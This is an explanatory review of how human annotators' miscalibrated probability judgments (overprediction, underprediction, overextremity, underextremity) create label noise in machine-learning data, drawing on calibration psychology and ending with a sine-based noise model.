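# Miscalibrated human annotators as a source of label noise: overprediction, underprediction, overextremity and underextremity

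## What does it mean for a training label to be wrong, or for an annotator to be miscalibrated?

Most machine learning models learn from examples labelled by people, who are called annotators. A nurse might mark whether a record shows an infection, or a paid worker on a website might pick the word that fits a photograph. Researchers call errors in these labels "label noise". Some errors come from haste or slips. Others occur because annotators misjudge how sure they should be, which psychologists call miscalibration. A miscalibrated person's probabilities tend to be consistently too high, too low, too close to certainty or too close to an even chance. Psychologists have documented these patterns since the 1970s, while research on label noise has mostly concerned labels that flip at random.

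Suppose a physician reviews hospital records and labels 100 of them "urinary tract infection, 90% sure", but only 70 of those patients had one. The usual training pipeline keeps "infection" and drops the 90%, because most classification methods accept only a definite class. All 100 records then enter the training set as infections, and 30 of those labels are wrong. A pipeline that keeps her number enters each record as 0.9 infection and 0.1 no infection, so together the records count as 90 infections. That is closer to the true 70 than 100 is, but still too high.

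Her overconfidence did not cause the 30 wrong labels. "Infection" was the best single guess on such records whether its probability was 70% or 90%, so a perfectly calibrated colleague who wrote "infection, 70% sure" would have sent the same 30 errors through the usual pipeline. The first annotator's miscalibration affects only her stated confidence, and it shows only across many records, because you can't tell from a single record that "90% sure" was wrong.

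### Hard and soft labels

"Infection" on its own is a hard label, a single class with no stated uncertainty. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 is a soft label, which gives a probability for each class. Soft labels come from stated probabilities, confidence scores or votes, and what the numbers mean depends on the source.

The most direct way to get an annotator's probability is to ask for it. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, recruited 248 people to label pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each person gave the most likely class with a probability, could add a second class with its probability, and ticked the classes that the picture definitely did not show. If someone answered truck 70% and automobile 20%, the researchers spread the remaining 10% across the classes that the person had not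 ruled out, so even a stated probability depends partly on the researchers' choices. With M annotators, the soft label for a class is the average of the M probabilities.

In other data sets, annotators choose a class and score their confidence in it. *Learning with Confidence* (de Vries and Thierens, 2024) uses a real data set much like the physician's, called UrinCheck, in which medical experts labelled 906 urine cultures from 810 patients and scored their confidence from 5 to 10. Dividing the score by ten gives the soft label, so "infection" with a score of 8 becomes 0.8 infection and 0.2 no infection. An expert who gave a score of 6 or below discussed the case with a colleague until they agreed, and every final score was at least 6. No final label therefore puts the probability of infection strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The discussions may have resolved the doubtful cases, or they may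 have raised confidence without adding much information, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. With more than two classes, a confidence score also doesn't specify how the remaining probability divides among the other classes.

Often annotators aren't asked how confident they are, and the soft label is the share of annotators who chose each class. CIFAR-10H, an earlier relabelling of CIFAR-10 pictures, averages about 51 votes per picture, compared with about six annotators per picture for Collins and colleagues. Few data sets have as many votes per item as CIFAR-10H. Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) note in *Crowd-Calibrator* that most language data sets have only three to five annotations per item. With three votes on a yes-or-no question, the share can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1.

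A vote share can also differ greatly from what the annotators believe. Collins and colleagues imagine a picture on which every annotator is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another. They all vote for the more likely class, so the vote share is 100% and the labels don't record the annotators' doubt. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which the vote share is too low. If annotators make independent mistakes and 60% of them give the same answer, that answer is far more than 60% likely to be right. For example, with 101 annotators who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. So a vote share can be a badly calibrated probability even when every annotator is well calibrated.

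Some researchers avoid asking annotators for numerical estimates because people are poor at giving them. For *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had 480 people look at handwritten digits and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten possibilities. In one of their two weightings, an "unsure" counts half as much as a "yes", so a person who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes two thirds for 4 and one third for 9. The half is a convention, so the problem of calibration moves from the annotator to whoever picks the weight.

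### Calibration, and what it leaves out

An annotator is calibrated when stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Write q for the reported probability and y = 1 for an item that belongs to the class. Calibration then requires P(y = 1 | q) = q for every value of q that the annotator uses. Suppose the physician labels 400 records and somebody later establishes who had an infection:

| Stated probability | Records | Infections | Observed frequency | Gap |
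|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Her probabilities add up to 170 infections and 165 occurred, so on average she is nearly right. The errors sit at the two ends and almost cancel. A calibration curve makes them visible by plotting the observed frequency against the stated probability; a calibrated judge's points fall on the diagonal, and hers lie above it at 0.1 and below it at 0.9. (Noise models usually swap the axes and plot what the annotator reports against what is true.)

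Expected calibration error summarizes the table in one number. It groups the judgments into bins by stated probability, takes the absolute gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the items. For the physician, that is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.125 × 0 + 0.125 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.20, or about 0.11.

The way machine learning researchers usually compute calibration error can hide overprediction. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives the common definition, which bins items by the probability of the *chosen* class and compares it with how often that choice was correct. A record with a 0.1 chance of infection then counts as "no infection" at 0.9. An annotator who overstates infection everywhere might assign 0.1 to 100 records with no infections among them, and 0.9 to another 100 with 80 infections. The common definition puts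 all 200 judgments in the same bin, with a stated confidence of 0.9, and 180 of the 200 choices are correct. The calibration error is therefore zero, although every probability is ten percentage points too high. For studying annotators, it seems safer to measure calibration for one fixed class, as in the table.

Calibration also doesn't measure whether a judge can tell items apart. A colleague who skips the records and writes "41.25%" on all 400 is perfectly calibrated, because 165 out of 400 is 41.25%. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) makes the same point about a predictor that always outputs the base rate: calibration is necessary, but far from sufficient, for matching each item's true probability p.

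The usual measure of how well someone tells items apart is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it as the proportion of pairs, each made up of one person with the condition and one without, in which the person with the condition received the higher probability. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. If ties count half, the physician scores about 0.74 and her colleague exactly 0.5. Replacing her probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with the observed frequencies of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 would reduce her calibration error on these records to zero without changing her AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities.

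Miscalibration can change who gets treated even when AUC barely differs. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year heart risk that an earlier study had tested on two million patients. Their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% risk threshold, the well-calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other, which overstated risk, selected 206.

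Such errors are sometimes better expressed in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), than in probability. Going from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the chance of being wrong, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 changes it little. In log-odds, the first step is 0.70 and the second is 0.04. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99 have log-odds of 0, 0.85, 2.20 and 4.60, and certainty has infinite log-odds. People seem to perceive proportions somewhat like this. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*, a study of number sense and probability judgment, reports that the difference between 0.99 and 1 feels larger to them than the difference between 0.50 and 0.51. Psychologists also use log-odds to model distorted judgments, because many distortions are close to straight lines on that scale. *Dissecting Bayes* applies such a model to people's estimates of probability from small samples.

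### Where miscalibration sits among kinds of label noise

Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, sort label noise by what the chance of an error depends on. If the noise is "completely at random", the chance doesn't depend on the item at all, as when a tired worker occasionally hits the wrong key. If it is "at random", the chance depends on the item's true class. For example, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected three new labels for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, and found that workers confused trucks and automobiles roughly 25–30% of the time, far more often than most other pairs. If the noise is "not at random", the chance depends on the item itself. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which attracts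 more wrong labels than a sharp one.

A transition matrix describes label noise by giving the probability that an item of true class i receives label j. In noise completely at random, errors fall evenly on all classes. In noise at random, error rates can differ between classes, but the matrix is the same for every item. In the most general case, each item has its own matrix. Random slips are "probably easy to fix", according to Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, while errors on items that people find difficult seem harder to fix. Real human labels seem to contain the harder kind of error, since a matrix that depended only on class did not adequately describe the errors in Wei and colleagues' data.

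Miscalibration is hard to place in this scheme because, as de Vries and Thierens explain, its class depends on whether the labels are soft or hard. A miscalibrated annotator reports a true probability p as q = g(p), so two items with the same p receive the same q, however different they are otherwise. Since the "true label" of a soft-labelled item is its probability, this noise depends only on the true label, and they class it as "at random". Converting the labels to hard ones changes the classification. Suppose two patients both have an infection, but one patient's record makes infection 95% likely and the other's makes it 55% likely. An annotator whose probabilities are too low might report 0.90 and 0.45. Rounding to the likelier class gives "infection" for the first patient and "no infection" for the second. Both patients belong to the same true class, but the content of their records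 determines which label is wrong, so the noise is now "not at random".

### Error and honest disagreement

Every record so far has had a fact behind it, but many labelling tasks have no such fact, or no obvious one. For example, no laboratory test can settle whether a joke is offensive. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the term *human label variation* for differences between annotators that may be legitimate, and it lists separating errors from signal among the open challenges.

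*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a measurement and divides its errors into three kinds. Some come from the item, such as the ambiguous sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". Some come from lasting traits of the annotator, such as a lack of medical knowledge that leads someone to reject a true claim about vitamin D every time it appears. The rest are temporary lapses, where the same person answers the same question differently on another day. Miscalibration involves both the annotator and the item, because the distortion is the annotator's but the size of the error it causes depends on the item's probability. The paper also allows for tasks in which each annotator has their own true answer, so two people can disagree without either having made an error.

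Applied naively to such tasks, a calibration metric can give a poor score to the best possible description of human opinion. Baan and colleagues showed this on a data set in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. They scored a hypothetical classifier that outputs the exact vote shares for every item. Its expected calibration error was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. Its top answer always matched the majority, so its accuracy was 100%, but its average confidence was only about 75%, and the metric counted the difference as error.

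Whether an annotator is miscalibrated depends on what her probability refers to. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) separates two readings of a probability, the chance that an answer is correct and the share of people who would give it. It shows that researchers' explanations of calibration, including the phrase "true probabilities", often fit both. If an annotator believes that 90% of readers would find a joke offensive, but only 70% would, she is miscalibrated on the second reading. If she simply finds the joke offensive when others do not, she has made no probability judgment and so cannot be miscalibrated.

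To define "true probability", we therefore need a reference outcome that settles which items belong to the class, and a statement of what the annotator could see. The CIFAR-10 pictures got their classes largely from the web searches that found them at full size, whereas the CIFAR-10H annotators saw only shrunken versions and were naturally less sure. When Ushio and colleagues plugged the CIFAR-10H vote shares into a formula for the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, the result was higher than the error rate of an existing model. The annotators had not necessarily misjudged anything, because classifying the shrunken pictures was a harder task.

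Some data sets have a reference outcome and others only seem to. For an ordinary handwritten digit, the reference outcome is the digit its writer meant. When Pavlovic and colleagues relabelled a sample of these digits, the most popular answer differed from the original label about 3% of the time. They also relabelled artificial digits that a neural network had made by blending two others, with original labels supplied by a model. The two differed about 33% of the time, but this cannot count as an error rate for either the new labels or the original ones, because no writer meant any particular digit. In UrinCheck, whether a patient had an infection is a matter of fact, but there is no independent record of it. A urine culture cannot establish an infection without symptoms, and the hospital's files did not record the diagnosis in a structured form, so the only label is the experts' reading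 of the notes. Nobody can tell from these data whether the experts who wrote "9" were right 90% of the time.

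## What are the four patterns of miscalibration, and when do people show them?

Unlike the makers of UrinCheck, psychologists can check people's probabilities, because they ask about facts they can look up, such as a country's population, or events they can wait for, such as rain tomorrow. Decades of such studies have found regular patterns in people's errors. Researchers still disagree about how much of these patterns comes from faulty judgment and how much from random error in the answers.

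### The patterns and their calibration curves

Griffin and Brenner (2004), in *Perspectives on probability judgment calibration*, distinguish four patterns, which de Vries and Thierens later applied to annotators. Annotators who overpredict a class give it probabilities that are too high across the scale, and those who underpredict it give probabilities that are too low. Overextremity means giving probabilities too close to 0 and 1, and underextremity means giving probabilities too close to one half. The invented numbers below show each pattern for items whose true probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

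| Pattern | Reports for 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | Calibration curve |
|---|---|---|
| Overprediction | 0.30, 0.65, 0.90 | Below the diagonal |
| Underprediction | 0.10, 0.35, 0.70 | Above the diagonal |
| Overextremity | 0.10, 0.50, 0.90 | Flatter than the diagonal |
| Underextremity | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 | Steeper than the diagonal |

Observed frequency is on the vertical axis, so when reports of 0.9 correspond to an observed frequency of 0.8, the point falls below the diagonal. An overextreme annotator's curve is flatter than the diagonal because her reports spread over more of the scale than the observed frequencies do. The physician whose reports of 0.1 and 0.9 corresponded to observed frequencies of 0.2 and 0.7 is overextreme.

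The patterns can also combine. For example, a person's probabilities can be both too high on average and too spread out. De Vries and Thierens group overprediction and overextremity as "overconfidence", and underprediction and underextremity as "underconfidence". These broader terms can mislead, because an annotator who overpredicts infection is too sure when she thinks a patient has one, but not sure enough when she thinks the patient doesn't.

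### Why the response scale matters

Much of the psychological evidence comes from quizzes that use one of two response scales. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) illustrates both with the question of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. On the half-range scale, people pick an answer and state the probability that they are right, which can't sensibly be below 50%. On the full-range scale, the researcher names one of the answers in advance and people state the probability that it is right, from 0 to 100%.

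Overprediction and overextremity can look identical on the half-range scale, because a probability that is too high is also too close to 1. Suppose half of a set of records have an 80% chance of infection and half have a 20% chance. An annotator who overpredicts would report infection probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, while an overextreme annotator would report 0.9 and 0.1. On the first half of the records, both would answer "infection, 90% sure" and be right 80% of the time, so those answers can't show which bias each annotator has.

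On the other half of the records, the first annotator would answer "no infection, 70% sure" and the second "no infection, 90% sure". The first is underconfident here, which cancels her overconfidence on the other records, much as overprediction disappeared from the calibration error for the chosen class. The difference between the two annotators is visible on the full-range scale, where the true probability is 0.2, so the first annotator's 0.3 is too high and the second's 0.1 is too low.

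Annotators' confidence ratings can often be converted into probabilities of a particular class. If the file records which class each annotator chose, "no infection, 70% sure" becomes a 0.3 probability of infection. This doesn't work for a typical quiz, because the order of the answers is arbitrary and there is no class to overpredict. Half-range quizzes can therefore show that people are too sure of their own answers, but not whether they overstate one particular outcome.

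### How well calibrated people are

In their review, Lichtenstein and colleagues found overconfidence in most tasks. People also acted as if they could distinguish degrees of uncertainty much more finely than they could. When people gave ranges for unknown quantities, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Weather forecasters were the exception, with quite good calibration. They had put probabilities on their forecasts daily for years, and Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this practice may explain their skill, though they note that there was little research on training.

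Instructions and money don't seem to be enough to prevent overconfidence. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) describes an experiment, run with Chip Heath, in which people answered questions with four possible answers and rated their confidence from 25% to 100%. The researchers explained calibration to them and warned that both overconfidence and underconfidence would hurt their results in a later betting game. The 26 people who played for cash were 60% confident on average and got 47% right. The 29 who took part for course credit were 53% confident and got 43% right.

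The size of the error depends heavily on how hard the questions are. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of the effect comes from measuring overconfidence as average confidence minus the proportion correct.

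One problem is that the half-range confidence scale stops at 50% and 100%. People who get half the questions right therefore can't score as underconfident on average, and people who get them all right can't score as overconfident. Any careless use of the scale then produces overconfidence on hard sets of questions and underconfidence on easy ones.

Another problem is that the proportion correct is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence. Suppose four people are each 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run. On one short test, two of them get 80% and two get 70% by chance. The first two look underconfident by five points and the other two look overconfident by five, which produces a hard–easy effect even though all four are perfectly calibrated.

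Juslin and colleagues corrected for both problems in 17 samples from their own laboratory. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. After it, the drop was only 0.20 points (95% margin of error ±0.27), so the remaining effect could be zero.

Overconfidence also depends on how the questions are chosen. Quiz writers like questions with surprising answers, which people get wrong by reasoning sensibly. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 samples with hand-picked questions and 35 with questions drawn at random from a defined set, such as all the countries in the world. Average confidence was 73% in both groups. Accuracy was 64% on the hand-picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was nine points in the first group and one in the second. Some of the gap remained between sets of equal difficulty. On sets where people got 65% right,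 overconfidence was ten points for hand-picked questions and five for random ones.

If annotators are tested mostly on tricky items with known answers, they may look overconfident on the test but be fairly well calibrated on their ordinary work.

Forecasts of real events show a similar pattern. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about three percentage points, and the excess was concentrated in the most confident forecasts. But these volunteers practised for months and many had training, so they are probably better calibrated than most people who label data.

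### Attending to the case and neglecting the class

All four patterns may have the same explanation. On this view, people base a probability on how strongly the details of a case point to an outcome. They pay too little attention to facts about the whole class of cases, particularly how common the outcome is and how reliable such details are.

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992), Griffin and Tversky distinguish the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how trustworthy it is. A glowing letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer praises everybody. They argue that people are overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

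For example, suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, but you don't know which. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of a heads bias by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails matters. Four heads in five tosses and ten heads in seventeen both give a difference of three, so both make a heads bias about 77% likely, even though 80% heads looks much more impressive than 59%.

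Griffin and Tversky's experiments compared samples of 5 and 17 in this way. In Tversky's summary, people overestimated the probability when the sample was small and its proportion extreme, and underestimated it when the sample was large and its proportion moderate. He thinks this also explains a result from repeated games in which two players could cooperate or defect. People were overconfident when they predicted the choices of someone they had met briefly, but slightly underconfident about their own choices, on which they had far more evidence.

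The same reasoning applies to base rates. A judge who responds only to the case gives the same record the same probability wherever it comes from. In *A Case-Based Model of Probability and Pricing Judgments*, Brenner, Griffin and Koehler (2012) model the log-odds of a judge's report as a straight-line function of the strength of the evidence. To stay calibrated, the judge has to raise the whole line when the outcome becomes more common and make it steeper when the evidence becomes more diagnostic, meaning better at separating cases with the outcome from cases without it. A purely case-based judge keeps the same line everywhere, so she overpredicts rare outcomes and underpredicts common ones, and she is overextreme when the evidence is weakly diagnostic and underextreme when it is highly diagnostic.

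Suppose a physician writes "90%" whenever a record looks like an infection and "10%" whenever it doesn't. She is perfectly calibrated on a ward where half the patients have an infection, and where the odds of infection are multiplied by nine if the record looks like one and divided by nine if it doesn't. She then moves to other wards and keeps writing the same two numbers. We can calculate how often the patients given each number have an infection on a new ward from the overall odds of infection there and the factor by which the look of the record changes those odds.

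| Patients with an infection | Evidence changes the odds by a factor of | Infections when she writes "90%" | Infections when she writes "10%" | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 50% | 10% | Overprediction and overextremity |
| 25% | 27 | 90% | 1% | Overprediction and underextremity |
| 75% | 3 | 90% | 50% | Underprediction and overextremity |
| 75% | 27 | 99% | 10% | Underprediction and underextremity |

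She has the same habits on every ward but shows all four patterns across them. Her two errors are equally large in this example, so on each ward they cancel at one end of the scale and add up at the other. If we checked only her confident "infection" labels, we would find nothing wrong on two of the four wards.

The account also predicts a hard–easy effect, since a task is hard when the evidence separates the cases poorly. It suggests that "overconfident" may describe a person doing a particular task better than the person in general. An annotator's calibration on one data set may therefore be a poor guide to her calibration on another where the class is rarer or the items are clearer. People also miss a larger share of a class's examples when they seldom see one, which is called the prevalence effect.

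#### Tests on experts and in the laboratory

Koehler, Brenner and Griffin (2002) reviewed the judgments of physicians, weather forecasters and other experts at work for these patterns. According to Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, the review found what case-based judgment predicts: experts overpredicted rare outcomes, underpredicted common ones, and were too extreme or not extreme enough depending on how predictable the outcome was. Weather forecasters show that miscalibration is not inevitable. De Vries and Thierens cite a study that found both overprediction and underprediction among nurses.

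Åstebro and Koehler ran their own test on a Canadian service that advises inventors. Its experts score each idea on 37 attributes, then judge overall whether it will reach the market. Conditions favoured good judgment, because the experts were full-time and well trained, followed a structured procedure and could consult a large library of past reviews. But most inventions fail, and it is hard to tell in advance which will succeed, so the theory predicts both overprediction and overextremity. The researchers traced the outcomes of 559 ideas and found both. The experts still ranked the ideas well, which suggests that they assessed individual cases accurately but erred when turning their impressions into probabilities.

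Experts differ in many ways besides their base rates, so experiments give a cleaner test. Brenner and colleagues built a simulated stock market in which people saw each company's sales and costs, judged whether its share price would rise, and then learned whether it did. In the first study, prices rose for either 30% or 70% of the companies, and the sales and cost figures were either weakly or strongly related to the outcome. Each participant judged 100 companies and was paid for accuracy on the last 80.

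Afterwards the researchers asked how many of the 100 companies had risen. The people who had been giving probabilities answered, on average, 34 in the market with few rises and 76 in the market with many, so they had learned the base rate quite well. They had a much weaker sense of how informative the figures were. They thought they had predicted about 73 companies correctly when the figures were strong and 68 when the figures were weak, a difference that was not statistically significant.

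In an earlier experiment, in 2005, the same researchers found that people adjusted their probabilities partly for the base rate and not at all for the quality of the evidence. So people can know a base rate and still not use it enough. This suggests that telling annotators how common a class is may reduce overprediction without removing it. It also suggests that overextremity will be harder to prevent, because people don't seem to notice how good their evidence is, even with feedback on every item.

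### Events that seem knowable

People's probabilities also depend on what kind of uncertainty they think they face. Uncertainty is epistemic when the answer is knowable, as with a trivia question, and aleatory when the outcome seems random, as with the next roll of a die. In four studies reported in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017) found that people gave more extreme probabilities when an event seemed more knowable and less random.

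In their opening demonstration, they asked 75 basketball fans about three upcoming games and varied only the wording of the question. One group read that Chicago would play Detroit on March 21 and gave the probability of a Chicago win. The other group read that the teams would play on three dates and judged the same March 21 game. Seeing the game as one of several should make its randomness more obvious. The average probability of a Chicago win was 72% in the first group and 63% in the second. Across all three games, the first group's answers were on average 14 to 21 percentage points from 50%, compared with 9 to 15 points for the second group.

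Tannenbaum and colleagues argue that the kind of uncertainty changes how people convert an impression of the evidence into a number, but not which outcome they favour. If so, seeing an event as knowable shouldn't make people right more often. Their probabilities will distinguish more sharply between likely and unlikely events, which will worsen calibration where people are already overconfident. This may be one reason quizzes show more overconfidence than sports predictions do.

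Most labelling tasks resemble a quiz in this respect, because the photograph already shows a truck or doesn't, and the patient already has an infection or doesn't. If the result carries over to annotators, they should tend towards overextremity. Asking "of 100 records like this one, how many show an infection?" might then produce more moderate answers than asking about a single record.

### Random error that looks like overconfidence

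Random error can produce a flat calibration curve even when a judge has no systematic bias. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) raised this objection, which applies to nearly all the calibration curves that psychologists had collected. Studies that grouped judgments by the true probability had generally found underconfidence, while studies that drew calibration curves, which group judgments by the reported probability, had generally found overconfidence. The paper showed that random error in the reports can produce both results from the same data.

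Suppose, for example, that the true log-odds of a set of items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An annotator reports the true log-odds plus an independent random error, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. She has no tendency to report values that are too high, too low or too extreme.

Among items with the same true log-odds, her errors average zero, so her average report equals that true value. For example, when the true probability is 90%, or 2.20 in log-odds, her reports also average 2.20.

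Now take all the items that received the same report. The reports have variance 2, because the variance of the truth and the variance of the error add up. The covariance between truth and report is 1, since the error is unrelated to the truth. The average truth for a given report is the report multiplied by the covariance and divided by the variance of the reports:

average true log-odds = (1/2) × reported log-odds

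So when she reports log-odds of 2.20, or 90%, the true log-odds average only 1.10. Converting each item's true log-odds to a probability and averaging the results shows that about 73% of these items belong to the class. Her calibration curve is much flatter than the diagonal and looks like a textbook case of overextremity.

The two results are compatible because the errors in her extreme reports are a biased sample of all her errors. A report of 90% sometimes comes from an item at 90% with no error, but it more often comes from a less extreme item with an upward error, because less extreme items are more common. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

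The model also reproduces the puzzle that Erev and colleagues started from. If we average her reports as probabilities instead of log-odds, items with a true probability of 90% receive an average report of about 87%, because an error can raise a report by at most ten points but can lower it by many more. She therefore seems slightly underconfident when we group items by their true probability, but badly overconfident when we group them by her report.

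With a rare class, random error can look like overprediction. Suppose the true log-odds have a mean of −2 instead of 0, so that about 16% of items belong to the class, and nothing else changes. Only about 29% of the items she reports as 50% belong to the class. Her curve lies below the diagonal over most of the scale, although for each true value, her reports still average to that value.

Juslin and colleagues applied this kind of model to almost 40,000 answers to randomly drawn questions, all from their laboratory. They assumed that people's underlying judgments were well calibrated but that people made random errors in using the scale. An error with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points was enough to reproduce the calibration curve closely.

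#### Reading an annotator's curve

An annotator's calibration curve can be flat for at least two reasons. She may consistently exaggerate, or she may be unbiased but inconsistent. An annotator who doubled the true log-odds with no random error would report 90% for items whose true probability is 75%. The inconsistent annotator in the example reports 90% for items that average 73%. A curve from a few hundred labels could not distinguish the two.

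The difference doesn't matter much to someone who only wants to know what probability to assign when an annotator says "90%", since it is about three quarters in both cases. It matters more to someone who plans to average several annotators, because averaging cancels independent errors but not a shared habit of exaggerating. It also matters for correction, because halving the exaggerator's log-odds recovers the information about the items exactly, while the inconsistent annotator's reports have lost some of that information and rescaling can't restore it.

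Asking her to label the same items again would help distinguish exaggeration from inconsistency. The exaggerator would give the same answers twice, so her two sets of reports would have a correlation of 1, compared with 0.5 for the inconsistent annotator. The test is imperfect because she may remember her first answers or misread the same record in the same way both times. Juslin and colleagues separate measurement errors from lasting mismatches between confidence and accuracy, and repeated labelling detects only errors that change from one occasion to the next.

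#### Replies to the objection

Several psychologists answered that overconfidence was more than a statistical artefact. In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996) defended it against psychological and methodological criticisms. Harvey (1997) replied that the people making the regression argument seemed to use "overconfidence" to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. He also noted that some overconfidence appeared to remain when researchers chose their questions fairly. The dispute continued in 2000, when the journal that had published Erev and colleagues printed a critique titled *Should observed overconfidence be dismissed as a statistical artifact?*

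Part of the disagreement seems to be about what "overconfidence" means. If it means that events given a 90% chance happen less than 90% of the time, the annotator in the example is overconfident, even though the cause is random error. She isn't if it means a tendency to exaggerate. The first meaning is enough for deciding how far to trust a label, but explaining how people think requires the second.

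The coin experiments offer a better answer than the definitions because the correct probability is known for every sample, so Griffin and Tversky could plot the median judgment against it. Random error of the kind in the example does not change that median, and other kinds would tend to pull judgments towards the middle of the scale. Neither would make people overestimate the probability after five tosses and underestimate it after seventeen. The stock market studies have a similar advantage. Brenner and colleagues related each person's reports to the evidence on the screen, and random error in the reports does not bias the slope of that relationship.

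People do seem to neglect base rates and the quality of evidence, at least in these tasks. The evidence for a general tendency to exaggerate is weaker. Juslin and colleagues could not find a single study with randomly drawn two-choice questions where people got more than 75% right and were still significantly overconfident. Annotation projects usually have less information than either kind of experiment. At best they have each item's true class, and they almost never have the probability of that class given what the annotator could see.

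## How is a miscalibrated annotator written as a noise model?

Because real annotation projects seldom have true probabilities, researchers studying the effects of miscalibration often create data with a known p for each item, then apply a distortion function g to get q = g(p). An annotator with no distortion has g(p) = p, and the four patterns depart from that line in different ways. Because the true probability is now on the horizontal axis, an overextreme annotator's curve is steeper than the diagonal in the middle of the scale, not flatter.

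### The sine model

De Vries and Thierens use one formula for all four patterns:

q = p + (β/ε) · sin(επp)

Here β is the strength of the distortion and ε is either 1 or 2. With ε = 1, the sine term forms a single positive hump, so a positive β raises every probability between 0 and 1 and a negative β lowers it. With ε = 2, the sine term is positive below 0.5 and negative above it, so a positive β pulls probabilities towards 0.5 and a negative β pushes them away. Probabilities of 0 and 1 never change, and neither does 0.5 when ε = 2.

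| Pattern | ε | β | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overprediction | 1 | 0.3 | 0.376 | 0.685 | 0.976 |
| Underprediction | 1 | −0.3 | 0.024 | 0.115 | 0.624 |
| Overextremity | 2 | −0.3 | 0.057 | 0.312 | 0.943 |
| Underextremity | 2 | 0.3 | 0.343 | 0.488 | 0.657 |

Overprediction at this strength turns 0.4 into 0.685, so the annotator favours the wrong class. Overextremity and underextremity can't change which class the annotator favours, because they leave 0.5 unchanged. The amount of distortion at a given β also depends on ε, with a largest shift of 0.3 when ε = 1 and 0.15 when ε = 2. For this kind of reason, De Vries and Thierens warn against comparing noise types at equal strength.

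An annotator who reports distorted probabilities still ranks the items correctly if the slope of the function, 1 + πβ·cos(επp), never becomes negative. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, this holds whenever |β| is at most 1/π, or about 0.318. Above that limit, underextremity reverses the order of some items. At β = 0.5, for example, the annotator would report 0.53 for an item at 0.45 and 0.47 for an item at 0.55. The other three patterns would produce invalid probabilities, below 0 or above 1. De Vries and Thierens raise the strength |β| from 0 to 0.3, just inside the limit.

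Even within the limit, the function can be almost flat. At β = 0.3, underextremity compresses true probabilities from 0.41 to 0.59 into reports between 0.49 and 0.51. Before rounding, the reports keep the items in order, but an annotator who rounds to the nearest 5% would write "50%" for all of them.

De Vries and Thierens change the noise model in two ways before they train anything on these labels. First, they vary the strength of the distortion from item to item. For each item they draw x from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and report p plus x times the formula's shift. Under overprediction, the formula alone moves an item from 0.6 to 0.885. With x = 0.5 the item moves to 0.743, and with x = 1.5 it would exceed 1, so they cap it at 1. For about 2% of items x is negative, which reverses the direction of the shift. The labels therefore mix systematic bias with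 random error, and the guarantee about order no longer holds for individual items.

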